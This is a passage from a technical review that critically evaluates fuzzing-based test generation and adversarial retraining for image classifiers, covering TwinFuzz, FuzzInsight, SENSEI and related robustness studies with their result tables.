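The main experiment used eleven combinations of network and dataset, from small LeNets on MNIST to two vision transformers on ImageNet. For the initial adversarial training, Dai and colleagues altered 20% of the training images with PGD and FGSM and trained the networks on these and unaltered images. They then gave five test generators the same attack examples as seeds. Each generator produced a set of tests 10% the size of the training set, and the network trained further on them. The results below use the same attack for evaluation as for producing the seeds.

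| Training | DeepFool | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial adversarial training only | 28.6% | 48.1% | 45.5% |
| Then DeepXplore tests | 24.5% | 24.3% | 23.8% |
| Then DLFuzz tests | 25.8% | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| Then ADAPT tests | 34.8% | 41.5% | 39.9% |
| Then RobOT tests | 46.9% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
| Then TwinFuzz tests | 65.8% | 66.3% | 67.0% |

TwinFuzz gave the highest accuracy for every network and attack tested. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.6 points compared with the networks before any adversarial training.

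The three coverage-guided tools made the networks less robust against BIM and MIM. Even ADAPT, the best of them, lowered accuracy by 6.6 points under BIM and 5.6 under MIM, though it raised accuracy under DeepFool by 6.2. Dai and colleagues conclude that coverage is an unreliable guide to robustness and may even do harm. But the tools may not have caused all of the loss. In Ghamizi and colleagues' audit, fine-tuning on ordinary images alone could remove most of a network's robustness, and Dai and colleagues had no control that would detect this effect.

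Starting every tool from the same adversarial examples may also have put the others at a disadvantage, unless Dai and colleagues adapted them. RobOT's fuzzer pushes an image away from its current label and saves the image when the label changes. If the seed is a cat that the network labels "dog", the fuzzer pushes it away from "dog". If the label then changes to "cat", the fuzzer saves an image that the network labels correctly. DLFuzz has the same problem, since it compares the network's label for the altered image with its label for the seed.

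The averages also hide large differences between datasets. This table averages over the networks for each one.

| Dataset | DeepFool, before | DeepFool, after TwinFuzz | BIM, before | BIM, after TwinFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.1% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.1% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 81.9% |
| SVHN | 37.2% | 83.5% | 35.4% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.4% | 52.4% | 19.7% | 45.3% |
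| ImageNet | 25.2% | 47.5% | 39.0% | 51.3% |

Under BIM, TwinFuzz helped most where the initial training had achieved least. On MNIST, adversarial training had already raised accuracy to 87.8%, and the fuzzed tests added only three points. MNIST left less room for improvement, but we would also expect this pattern if the tests mostly produced gains that fuller adversarial training could have produced.

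Another likely cause of the very large gain against DeepFool on MNIST is that the networks had never trained on DeepFool examples before fine-tuning. Their initial training used PGD and FGSM examples. TwinFuzz then fine-tuned them on tests made from DeepFool examples and evaluated them on more DeepFool examples.

### Attacks and images unlike those used for testing

Dai and colleagues tested whether the benefit carried over between attacks by making seeds with one and evaluating the fine-tuned networks with another.

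| Attack for seeds | Attack for evaluation | Initial training only | RobOT | TwinFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | DeepFool | 28.6% | 36.2% | 53.6% |
| DeepFool | BIM | 48.1% | 47.7% | 60.7% |
| DeepFool | MIM | 45.5% | 47.0% | 59.8% |

About two-thirds of TwinFuzz's gain remained in each case, whereas RobOT's tests with DeepFool seeds added almost nothing against BIM and MIM. This is the study's best evidence that training on TwinFuzz's tests gives a network robustness that isn't specific to one attack.

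This generality is still narrow, because DeepFool, BIM and MIM all follow the network's gradients to find small pixel changes. BIM and MIM are also close relatives of the PGD and FGSM attacks used in the initial training. The experiment includes no rotations, blurs or gradient-free attacks, so it leaves untested the alterations that PGD training doesn't protect against.

Dai and colleagues made a harder test with PACS, a dataset of photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings. They trained two networks on the photographs, cartoons and sketches, then evaluated them on the paintings. They altered only 10% of the images in the initial adversarial training to avoid overfitting.

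| Network | Training | DeepFool | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Initial only | 31.4% | 22.0% | 13.7% |
| | Then RobOT | 32.3% | 20.7% | 16.3% |
| | Then TwinFuzz | 33.9% | 22.4% | 17.4% |
| ResNet-50-v2 | Initial only | 43.3% | 10.9% | 14.9% |
| | Then RobOT | 43.8% | 9.3% | 14.8% |
| | Then TwinFuzz | 45.3% | 12.1% | 17.4% |

On PACS, TwinFuzz's gains shrank to between 0.4 and 3.7 points. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of moving to an unfamiliar style, which is probably part of the explanation. But if the seeds came from the training styles, none of the PACS evaluation images could have been seeds. For the other datasets, Dai and colleagues do not specify whether the images used to generate the retraining tests were separate from the evaluation images. Leakage of the kind Ghamizi and colleagues found could therefore explain some of the difference between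 PACS and the other datasets, though nothing in the study confirms this.

### Removing one component at a time

Dai and colleagues also repeated the main experiment without the agreement check, without the similarity filter and without the information-bottleneck score. The accuracies below are calculated from the average drops they report.

| Version | DeepFool | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TwinFuzz | 65.8% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
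| Without the agreement check | 46.9% | 55.0% | 53.0% |
| Without the similarity filter | 46.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| Without the information-bottleneck score | 49.2% | 51.4% | 51.7% |
| RobOT | 46.9% | 54.8% | 53.5% |

Each component appears to matter a great deal, and Dai and colleagues call the information-bottleneck score "indispensable". But the results look rather strange when compared with RobOT's. Removing any one of the three components eliminates nearly all of TwinFuzz's advantage over RobOT, so any two seem to add almost nothing without the third.

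The components could depend on one another this strongly. For example, distorted seeds might spoil the fine-tuning however well the fuzzer alters them. It is harder to see why skipping only the agreement check should leave a fuzzer with clean-looking seeds and a better score doing no better than RobOT. The filters may also have changed how many seeds the fuzzer had, but Dai and colleagues do not report those numbers. They also do not report repeated runs, so we cannot tell how much these averages vary by chance.

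The result for the information-bottleneck score has a simpler explanation. Removing the score removes the cross-entropy loss as well as the entropy term, so the fuzzer follows FOL alone. A search only for steep places should produce worse training examples than one that raises the loss directly, whatever the merits of information-bottleneck theory. Dai and colleagues would have needed a version that dropped only the entropy term to find out whether that term helps, and that version would have been much closer to PGD.

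### The adversarial training that came first

Adversarial training can produce much stronger networks than the ones TwinFuzz started with. Dai and colleagues altered only a fifth of the training images and, judging by their description, made these examples once, before training began. On CIFAR-10, that would be 10,000 fixed adversarial examples, whereas full PGD training uses 50,000 new ones in every epoch.

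The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this made a difference. After the initial training, the ResNet-20 classified 22.9% of images correctly under BIM, and TwinFuzz raised this to 42.8%. Yan and colleagues' ResNet-20 reached 36.6% under PGD after ordinary PGD training. The attack settings may differ between the studies, so 42.8% is not necessarily better than 36.6%, but conventional training could clearly have improved the starting network a lot.

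Dai and colleagues offer another explanation for the weak starting point: CIFAR-10 and SVHN give an attack many more directions to exploit than MNIST does, so training on a few perturbations covers only a small part of them. This explanation is plausible, but it is also a good reason to train on more than a fifth of the images.

The CIFAR-10 networks were weak on ordinary images too. Before any adversarial training, the ResNet-20 had 76.0% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for Wang, Chen and colleagues' ResNet-20. A network this weak might improve with almost any further training.

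### Were the validation attacks new?

Dai and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of samples in "a perturbed validation set" that the network classifies correctly. They promise details of how they built these sets but never give any, and they do not state whether they reran the attacks on the fine-tuned networks.

Some clues suggest that the attack examples were a fixed set. Dai and colleagues write that they follow the practice of RobOT, which used one set of attack examples per dataset. In the code released by Wang, Chen and colleagues, a single script generates adversarial inputs both for choosing tests and for evaluating robustness.

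The 65.8% accuracy under DeepFool is a stronger clue, because the original version by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues keeps altering an image until the label changes. A new run on any network, robust or not, should leave accuracy close to zero, so Dai and colleagues either capped the attack in some way or used examples made against a different network.

Old DeepFool examples would be particularly easy to withstand. The attack multiplies its final change by 1.02, just enough to push the image over the decision boundary, so a slight movement of the boundary can make the network classify the image correctly again. Likewise, the toy classifier passed its old failing test after retraining, although its worst-case score had fallen.

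Even if the attacks were new, they were probably mild. After fine-tuning with TwinFuzz, the ResNet-20 for SVHN had 87.4% accuracy under DeepFool, close to its 91.8% on ordinary images. The LeNet-4 for MNIST had 90.1% accuracy under BIM before any fuzzing, whereas Yan and colleagues' LeNet-4 had only 9.6% under PGD, nearly the same attack, despite full PGD training. Dai and colleagues do not report the size limits or number of steps for their attacks, so readers cannot compare these numbers properly.

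Testing with AutoAttack would have settled much of this. In Ghamizi and colleagues' audit, one case of coverage-guided fine-tuning seemed to improve robustness slightly when tested with PGD, but AutoAttack revealed a large loss. TwinFuzz could have a similar problem, which DeepFool, BIM and MIM would probably not reveal.

### More PGD instead of fuzzed tests

Every tool in the main experiment supplied the same number of tests. This supports the conclusion that TwinFuzz's tests are better than RobOT's for this kind of fine-tuning, subject to the doubts about seeds and validation. However, the experiment did not include a copy of each network that received the same fine-tuning on new PGD examples.

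For CIFAR-10, TwinFuzz added 5,000 tests to a network that had trained on about 10,000 adversarial examples. The network after fine-tuning had therefore seen half as many adversarial examples again, and had also trained for longer. Comparing it with the network before fine-tuning cannot separate the benefit of fuzzing from the benefit of more adversarial training. (Dai and colleagues also describe the last step as fine-tuning "with the adversarial learning", which could mean that ordinary attacks continued alongside the fuzzed tests.)

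Two more copies of the network would have made the comparison much more informative. One would be trained on 5,000 PGD examples made against the current network, for the same number of epochs. The other would be trained on 5,000 of the original DeepFool, BIM or MIM examples, without fuzzing. If TwinFuzz beat the copy trained on unfuzzed examples, the gain would come from the agreement check, the filter and the fuzzer together. If it also beat the PGD copy under a new AutoAttack run, it would have added robustness beyond what the same amount of further adversarial training gives.

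The PGD copy would probably do well. In Ghamizi and colleagues' audit, adversarial fine-tuning with PGD helped the undefended CIFAR-10 network a great deal and the weakest robust one somewhat, but it did not help the four stronger ones. TwinFuzz's CIFAR-10 networks began closer to the undefended one, with 14.6% to 22.9% accuracy under BIM, so further PGD training could plausibly have produced much of the same improvement. TwinFuzz's code is public in nuwaLab's GitHub repositories, so the missing comparison should be fairly easy to run.

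## FuzzInsight: varied seeds against varied coverage criteria

CLOVER's tests came from many more seeds than RobOT's or ADAPT's, but they also differed in other ways, so its results cannot show how much the variety of seeds mattered. *FuzzInsight*, by Vivek Vekariya, Fathiyeh Faghih and Alexander Pretschner, comes closer to measuring that effect. It varied the rule for choosing seeds and the coverage criterion separately, then retrained networks on the tests from each combination.

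Seven criteria, three seed rules and four image datasets make 84 set-ups. The networks classify MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-100 images, which fall into 100 classes. Three of the criteria track individual neurons: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and boundary coverage. Three others measure surprise, one of which (MDSC) accounts for the spread of each class's training data. The last, latent space class dispersion (LSCD), measures how far an image's final-layer representation lies from the centre of its class.

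The fuzzer is a modified DeepHunter that adds fog, rain or blur to images, or changes their brightness or contrast. It sets no limit ε on pixel changes, because Vekariya and colleagues want robustness to weather and camera faults, not to adversarial noise. Its seeds are all the test images the network classifies correctly. If the network misclassifies an altered image, the fuzzer saves that image as a failing test. Otherwise, it keeps the altered image for further alteration only if the image raises coverage.

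### How the fuzzer chooses its next seed

Vekariya and colleagues measure seed variety by seed queue utilisation, the share of the original seeds that yield at least one failing test. If a fuzzer starts with ten seeds and finds 500 failures, all from three of those seeds, its utilisation is 30%.

TensorFuzz's rule leads to low utilisation because it picks at random from six images, five of which are the newest in the queue. It therefore mostly alters descendants of images it has just altered. DeepHunter's rule makes an image less likely to be chosen each time the fuzzer uses it, but it counts every altered version separately. A new version of a heavily used seed therefore starts with a high chance of selection, so the descendants of a few seeds can crowd out the rest.

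Equalized Sampling, the new rule, keeps one count for each original seed:

1. It takes the next image from the queue and identifies the original seed behind it.
2. It looks up how often the fuzzer has already selected that seed or its descendants.
3. If the count is no higher than a limit, normally 100, it adds one to the count and passes the image on for alteration.
4. Otherwise it moves to the next image in the queue and checks again.

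| Dataset | Seeds available | Utilisation, DeepHunter's rule | Utilisation, Equalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9,860 | 63.6% | about 79% |
| SVHN | 24,166 | 48.1% | 48.8% |
| GTSRB | 12,593 | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7,400 | about 82% | 99.4% |
| Average | | 64.61% | 77.58% |

(The two approximate figures are calculated from the averages.) TensorFuzz's rule averaged only 6.99%, with a maximum of 10.3% on CIFAR-100.

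The limit of 100 may have little to do with the improvement. If each of the 15,000 iterations selects one image, the limit guarantees only that the fuzzer will use at least about 150 different seeds, or 2% of those for CIFAR-100. Varying the limit from 50 to 250 changed utilisation by only about one percentage point. Vekariya and colleagues infer that having some limit matters more than its exact value. It seems at least as likely that the fuzzer rarely reached the limit and that the order of the queue accounted for most of the improvement. SVHN had more seeds than iterations, which would cap utilisation at 62% under any rule.

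### Accuracy on fuzzed images after retraining

To see whether the tests were useful, Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on the failures found under one criterion and evaluated it on failures found under others. The table shows results averaged over the criteria.

| Dataset | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.66% | 89.44% |
| SVHN | 7.12% | 68.63% |
| GTSRB | 1.13% | 77.94% |
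| CIFAR-100 | 0.39% | 85.44% |
| Average | 2.82% | 80.36% |

The starting accuracy is close to zero because the fuzzer saves only images that the network gets wrong. It should be exactly zero, so perhaps the images changed slightly when the program stored them. The average gain of 77.5 points is therefore a gain on images chosen because they fooled the network, not on foggy or blurred images in general. Even a network that handled nearly all foggy images would start near zero on the few that fooled it. A second network of the same design, trained from different random weights, would probably get a fair number of these images right without retraining.

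The choice of coverage criterion had little effect on the gain, but the rule for selecting seeds sometimes had a very large effect. On CIFAR-100, the gain averaged over all seven criteria was 84.05 points with Equalized Sampling, 77.40 with DeepHunter's rule and 23.95 with TensorFuzz's. This is the main evidence that variety among seeds matters more than the choice of coverage criterion.

Most of that evidence comes from the poor results of TensorFuzz's rule. Retraining on its tests lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 42.77 points, to about 31%. A network that misclassifies most clear photographs will also do badly on foggy ones. The tests came from only about 760 photographs (10.3% utilisation), and Vekariya and colleagues reasonably attribute the damage to overfitting. They also say they retrained on only the failing tests. If this means they left out the original training images,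 that would have made the overfitting worse.

The evidence that using more seeds helps is weaker when the two better rules are compared with each other. On MNIST and GTSRB, Equalized Sampling used 15 to 18 percentage points more of the seeds than DeepHunter's rule did, but the gains were nearly the same. On SVHN, where the two rules used almost the same share of seeds, DeepHunter's rule did slightly better. Equalized Sampling had a clear advantage only on CIFAR-100. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that seed variety matters more when the images within a class differ more, which is plausible but rests on one dataset.

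### Why the criteria made so little difference

All seven versions of the fuzzer started from the same photographs and applied the same kinds of alteration. They also appear to have saved every misclassified image, whether or not it raised coverage, so the criterion influenced only which correctly classified images stayed in the queue. Yang and colleagues had similarly found no significant difference between retraining on failures that raised coverage and on failures that did not.

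Vekariya and colleagues also report that fuzzing with LSCD raised coverage on the neuron-based criteria as much as fuzzing with those criteria did. Their coverage measurements have a strange pattern. The table shows the boundary coverage of each set of failing tests, with the criteria in the paper's order.

| Criterion guiding the fuzzer | SVHN | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 29.0% | 30.5% | 15.8% |
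| k-multisection coverage | 33.2% | 33.9% | 17.1% |
| Boundary coverage | 36.1% | 36.3% | 21.5% |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 38.0% | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| Distance-based surprise | 39.4% | 39.8% | 23.6% |
| MDSC | 28.3% | 31.5% | 16.5% |
| LSCD | 40.3% | 41.2% | 24.4% |

Apart from MDSC, every value is higher than the one before it on all three datasets, and the increases mostly get smaller. One would expect this if the program had carried its coverage total over from each set of tests to the next and had measured MDSC separately. If so, LSCD's values are high because it comes last in the list. The retraining results do not depend on these measurements.

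The criteria differed much more in running time. A run guided by LSCD took about two hours on average, while one guided by k-multisection coverage took more than two days. The faster criterion is the sensible choice for someone who has decided to use a coverage-guided fuzzer. But the experiment did not include a run without coverage guidance, so similar results from seven criteria do not show that any of them helped.

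*Seed Selection for Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Zhi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) included unguided random testing. From 200 random CIFAR-10 seeds, the unguided testing found about 3,460 failures, while DeepHunter guided by neuron coverage found 9,325 and TensorFuzz guided by k-multisection coverage found 2,457. Guidance can therefore increase the number of failures found, but it did not for every fuzzer.

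### The same photographs in retraining and evaluation

Vekariya and colleagues' retraining and evaluation sets may contain variants of the same photographs. The paper describes the sets as entirely disjoint because they came from fuzzing with different criteria, but every criterion started from the same seeds, and the paper describes no split by original photograph. A network could learn from a foggy version of one traffic sign and then be tested on a blurred version of the same sign. In Ghamizi and colleagues' audit, this kind of leakage inflated robustness by at least nine points on the robust networks.

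The overlap must have been nearly complete for Equalized Sampling on CIFAR-100. If the fuzzer found failures from 99.4% of the seeds under each criterion, any two criteria shared at least 98.8% of the seeds. After retraining, the network classified 85.4% of the held-out fuzzed images correctly but only about 77% of the ordinary test images. Part of the reason is that the seeds were the easier test images, which the original network had classified correctly. Even so, such high accuracy on images chosen because the network had misclassified them would be surprising unless it had already trained on other versions of the same photographs.

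Leakage also complicates the comparison between seed rules, because a rule that uses more seeds produces more overlap. Two unrelated selections would share about a tenth of their photographs under TensorFuzz's rule, which selects 10% of the seeds, and about 82% under DeepHunter's. The gains on CIFAR-100 (24, 77 and 84 points) rise in the same order as the overlap, so greater exposure to the evaluation photographs could explain some of the apparent benefit of diverse seeds. Overlap cannot easily explain the collapse in ordinary accuracy with TensorFuzz's rule, so that result remains good evidence against retraining on very few seeds.

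Splitting the photographs into two groups before fuzzing would have solved the problem. Separating the tests by criterion does little to solve it, because the criterion hardly affects which tests the fuzzer finds.

### Is ordinary test accuracy independent?

Ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.37 points on average after retraining. The retraining data included altered copies of test images, with the correct labels. On CIFAR-100, these copies came from about 7,360 of the 10,000 test images. Vekariya and colleagues still treat the original test set as an independent check because they did not retrain on it directly.

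Leakage alone does not explain the 3.42-point rise in ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-100 with Equalized Sampling. The original network had already classified every seed correctly, so the rise must come from test images that were not seeds. The retrained network must correctly classify at least 342 of the 2,600 images that the original misclassified. It therefore learned something that carried over to other photographs, although training on several thousand extra labelled photographs might have had the same effect without a fuzzer.

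The overlap is more likely to hide a loss of ordinary accuracy, because a network that has just trained on versions of 7,360 test images will probably still recognise the originals even if it has become worse at recognising new photographs. Vekariya and colleagues had set aside between 3,870 and 12,000 validation images for each dataset. If they had taken their seeds from these, the test set would have given an independent measure of ordinary accuracy.

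### Small pixel changes and the missing adversarial baseline

The *FuzzInsight* experiments do not include PGD, AutoAttack or any adversarially trained network, which is consistent with the paper's aim. The 80.36% is therefore accuracy on more fog, blur and brightness changes from the same fuzzer, not accuracy against an attacker who makes small pixel changes.

Experiments by Zhi and colleagues suggest how large the difference might be. The researchers used several methods to choose small sets of seeds, ran fuzzers from those seeds and retrained ordinary networks on the failures. They then tested the retrained networks on other failures from the same fuzzers and on FGSM and PGD examples. The table averages the results over MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

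| How they chose the seeds | Accuracy on fuzzed failures | Accuracy on FGSM and PGD examples |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 49.7% | 14.9% |
| For high neuron coverage | 51.8% | 14.9% |
| For high k-multisection coverage | 52.6% | 14.8% |
| For low confidence | 46.6% | 16.1% |

Choosing seeds that covered more of the network's behaviour helped slightly on fuzzed failures but did not help against the attacks. Low-confidence seeds produced far more failures (19,590 against 4,863 for random seeds in one SVHN comparison), but the retrained networks did worse on fuzzed failures. None of the methods reliably improved robustness.

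Zhi and colleagues varied which seeds they used but held the number fixed, so these results do not contradict the benefit of using more seeds. In a separate experiment on their companion page, *Time cost of seed selection*, they raised the number from 100 to 5,000. Coverage rose little after about 500 seeds. When k-multisection coverage guided the search, larger sets still yielded more distinct errors, though the growth was fairly flat for TensorFuzz and random testing. When neuron coverage guided it, the number of errors tended to level off for DeepHunter and random testing, and fluctuated or fell for TensorFuzz. New seeds can therefore keep exposing new errors after coverage levels off, depending on which criterion guides the fuzzer.

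An adversarially trained baseline might do better or worse than an ordinary network on FuzzInsight's images. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted images, especially those with fog and contrast changes, both of which Vekariya and colleagues' fuzzer uses. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) disputes the general view that adversarial training does not help with corruptions. If a PGD-trained network is weak on fog, fuzzed images could well add something its training lacked. Training a copy on randomly fogged and blurred images would show whether the same benefit is possible without a fuzzer.

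## SENSEI: test search inside the training loop

*Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) compared fuzzing with random alterations, using rotations, shifts and other camera effects. Its tool, SENSEI, uses a genetic search borrowed from software fuzzing. Unlike the fuzzer in *FuzzInsight*, SENSEI runs during training, so the network learns from newly altered images in every epoch.

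### How the genetic search works

SENSEI describes each altered version of an image by a list of numbers, one for each kind of change. In genetic algorithms such a list is called a chromosome. The full version has six kinds of change:

| Change | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Rotation | 30 degrees either way |
| Shift | 10% of the image size in any direction |
| Shear (slanting the image sideways) | Factor of −0.1 to 0.1 |
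| Zoom | 0.9 to 1.1 times the size |
| Brightness | Up to 32 levels out of 255, added or subtracted |
| Contrast | 0.8 to 1.2 times the pixel values |

The network first trains for one epoch on unaltered images, and each image gets a random set of chromosomes. In every later epoch, SENSEI does the following for each image:

1. It makes new chromosomes from the current ones. Mutation changes one number at random. Crossover takes the first few numbers from one chromosome and the rest from another.
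2. It discards any chromosome with a value outside the allowed range.
3. It applies each remaining chromosome to the original image, one change after another, and calculates the network's loss on the result.
4. It gives the network the version with the highest loss to train on, in place of the original.
5. It keeps the chromosomes with the highest losses as parents for the next epoch.

Because step 3 always starts from the original image, the changes do not pile up from one epoch to the next.

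This example covers one epoch for one picture of a traffic sign, with three candidates and invented losses. The parents from the previous epoch, written as (rotation, shift, shear), are (10°, 1 pixel, 0.05) and (−20°, −3 pixels, 0.02).

| Candidate | Origin | Rotation | Shift | Shear | Loss (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First parent, new rotation | 25° | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| B | Rotation from the first parent, the rest from the second | 10° | −3 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
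| C | Second parent, new shear | −20° | −3 | −0.08 | 0.4 |

The network trains on B. If A and B become the next parents, crossover could produce (25°, −3, 0.02), which combines A's large rotation with B's shift and may be harder than either. If the network learns to handle that shift from B, similar candidates will have lower losses and the search will move elsewhere.

### Adversarial training with a different set and search

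Gao and colleagues write their objective in the min-max form of Mądry and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\rho\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,t(\rho,x),\,y)\Big].$$

Here ρ is a chromosome, t(ρ, x) is the image x after the chromosome's changes, and S contains all the chromosomes within the allowed ranges. SENSEI is therefore adversarial training with rotations and brightness changes instead of small changes to individual pixels, and with a genetic search instead of PGD. Gao and colleagues avoided gradients because Engstrom and colleagues had found that gradient-based search gets stuck on rotations. SENSEI also runs one search throughout training, continuing from the previous epoch's parents, whereas PGD starts again each time it attacks an image.

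Worst-of-10 training, a method from Engstrom and colleagues, has the same objective as SENSEI but trains on the worst of ten random transformations. In the example, a worst-of-three version would have drawn three new random transformations instead of breeding A, B and C, and plain random augmentation would have drawn one. Comparing SENSEI with worst-of-10 training shows whether a fuzzer's search improves adversarial training when the perturbation set stays the same.

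### Comparison with random and worst-of-10 training

Gao and colleagues trained 15 networks: four for German traffic signs (GTSRB), three for Fashion-MNIST, four for CIFAR-10, two for SVHN house numbers and two that estimate age from IMDB face photographs. They counted a test image as robustly classified only if the network classified it correctly under every transformation in a set. The table shows average robust accuracy over five runs, with columns for just rotation, shift and shear and for all six kinds of change. They did not test all six on the faces.

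| Training | Three kinds of change | All six |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Random transformations | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| Worst of 10 | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| SENSEI | 79.9% | 66.0% |

SENSEI had the highest robust accuracy on every network, 1.6 to 11.9 points above worst-of-10 training. But most of the improvement over ordinary training came from simply including the right transformations in the training data. With three kinds of transformation, training on random ones added 61 points, choosing the worst of ten added another 10, and SENSEI's genetic search added fewer than 5 more. The search added more with six kinds, probably because ten random draws cover less of a larger space.

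This evaluation avoids two common faults in the testing literature. The test images were not seeds for the training examples, and the transformations did not come from an attack on an earlier version of the network. But the evaluation used the same kinds and ranges of transformation as training, so the results do not show whether SENSEI helps with blur or fog. The paper also does not specify m, the number of versions of each image, although a larger m makes the test harder.

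Gao and colleagues attribute the advantage to finding versions with a higher loss, and support this with curves of training loss. Those curves come from separately trained networks, so they reflect both the strength of the search and how much each network had learned. An experiment on the number of candidates is more convincing. On the three networks they tried, SENSEI with five candidates per image did at least as well as worst-of-10 training with ten (86.1% against 83.3% on traffic signs, 65.7% against 64.9% on CIFAR-10, and 79.3% against 79.2% on Fashion-MNIST). Five candidates also took about half as long as ten.

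### The same search budget after training

Gao and colleagues also compared SENSEI with test-and-retrain, using the same number of versions of each image for both. For example, if SENSEI tried ten versions of an image in each of 100 epochs, they generated 1,000 versions of it and tested them on the finished network. They then added the version with the highest loss to the training data and trained for five more epochs. The table shows robust accuracy for three kinds of change. The figures in the random column are averages of the results for individual networks.

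| Dataset | Random, during training | Retraining afterwards | Worst of 10, during training | SENSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 73.3% | 78.3% | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 63.0% | 68.2% | 75.1% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 43.7% | 65.8% | 70.7% |
| IMDB faces | 71.6% | 70.2% | 76.9% | 81.8% |
| SVHN | 65.6% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 80.2% |

Retraining on the hardest of up to a thousand or more versions of each image did worse on every dataset than training throughout on the worst of ten. On CIFAR-10 and the face images, it also did worse than training on random transformations. This is good evidence for moving the search into training. It does not isolate the benefit of attacking the current weights, because the retrained networks spent only five epochs on altered images, while the others trained on them almost from the start.

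### Skipping images that the network already handles

Engstrom and colleagues estimate that worst-of-10 training, which tries ten versions of every image, takes about six times as long as ordinary training. *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, an industrial case study with images of user interfaces, found that genetic augmentation made an image classifier more robust than two random methods did. Speed also mattered to the developers interviewed for the study, and one of its lessons was that augmentation should not slow training down.

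SENSEI-SA, the selective variant, stops searching for harder versions of an image once the network's loss on all the versions it has tried is no higher than 0.001. It starts again if the network misclassifies the image or the loss rises above that limit. (The paper has the search restart when the loss is *less* than the limit, which must be a slip.)

| Dataset | SENSEI-SA, robust accuracy | Worst of 10, minutes | SENSEI, minutes | SENSEI-SA, minutes |
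|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 86.1% | 18.4 | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.6% | 28.2 | 29.3 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.4% | 192 | 158 | 120 |
| IMDB faces | 81.1% | 946 | 962 | 952 |
| SVHN | 79.7% | 58.8 | 58.9 | 51.5 |

SENSEI-SA took an average of 25% less time than worst-of-10 training across the networks, and it was still 2.1 to 4.2 points more accurate. These times exclude transforming the images, which ran in parallel on another processor. SENSEI-SA saved no time on the face images because age was so hard to predict that it could skip very few of them.

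The rule for skipping images has to be strict. When Gao and colleagues skipped images based only on whether the network classified all their versions correctly, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.4% to 49.4%. A network can classify ten versions of an image correctly and still misclassify the next one, especially if its loss on some of them was high.

### Coverage instead of loss

Gao and colleagues also ran the genetic search with neuron coverage in place of the loss. Compared with the loss-guided version, robust accuracy was 3 points lower on traffic signs and within a point on the other four datasets. This is surprisingly good, given how little coverage helped in most of the retraining experiments. Large rotations and shifts may raise both coverage and loss, so both measures lead to much the same training images. The loss is still the better choice because calculating coverage made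 training take 50% longer.

### Small pixel changes as well as natural ones

SENSEI's results include no small-norm attacks such as FGSM or PGD, and none of its networks were PGD-trained first. Its 79.9% is therefore not comparable with robust accuracy under PGD, and it is unknown whether the search would have made a PGD-trained network more or less robust to small pixel changes.

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, studied both kinds of change together. Their attack applies hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and small pixel changes one after another. It uses gradients to set the strength of each change and searches for the most harmful order, which SENSEI keeps fixed. They took networks already adversarially trained against small pixel changes and trained them further against this combined attack. The table shows the results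 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | Five natural changes | Natural and small pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| Small pixel changes only | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Combined attack, random order | 82.3% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| Combined attack, searched order | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Adversarial training against small pixel changes alone left the network much weaker against natural changes than ordinary training did. Further training with the wider set then raised its accuracy on natural changes from 21.3% to 66.6%. Hsiung and colleagues did not train a control for longer on small pixel changes alone, but more of that training is unlikely to have produced this gain. So more varied examples can add a great deal of robustness to a network that has already had adversarial training. This did not require a fuzzer or coverage criterion,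 and the wider set mattered far more than the search for an order. The search added 0.6 and 3.0 points and increased training time from 16 hours to 28 on eight GPUs. Hsiung and colleagues also see signs of a trade-off between robustness to small pixel changes and robustness to natural changes.

### Searching over snow and rain

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to weather. The researchers used a generator trained to add realistic snow or rain to traffic signs, controlled by a list of numbers z. During training, they chose z for each image in one of three ways: one random draw, the worst of ten random draws, or ten steps of PGD on z. They compared these methods with PGD on pixels (ε = 8/255) and with AugMix, which blends several standard alterations of an image. The table shows accuracy in the heaviest rain, averaged over five runs.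 The networks in the last three rows trained on generated rain of that severity.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% |
| PGD on pixels | 54.0% |
| AugMix | 29.7% |
| Random rain | 59.2% |
| Worst of 10 | 59.5% |
| PGD on z | 62.8% |

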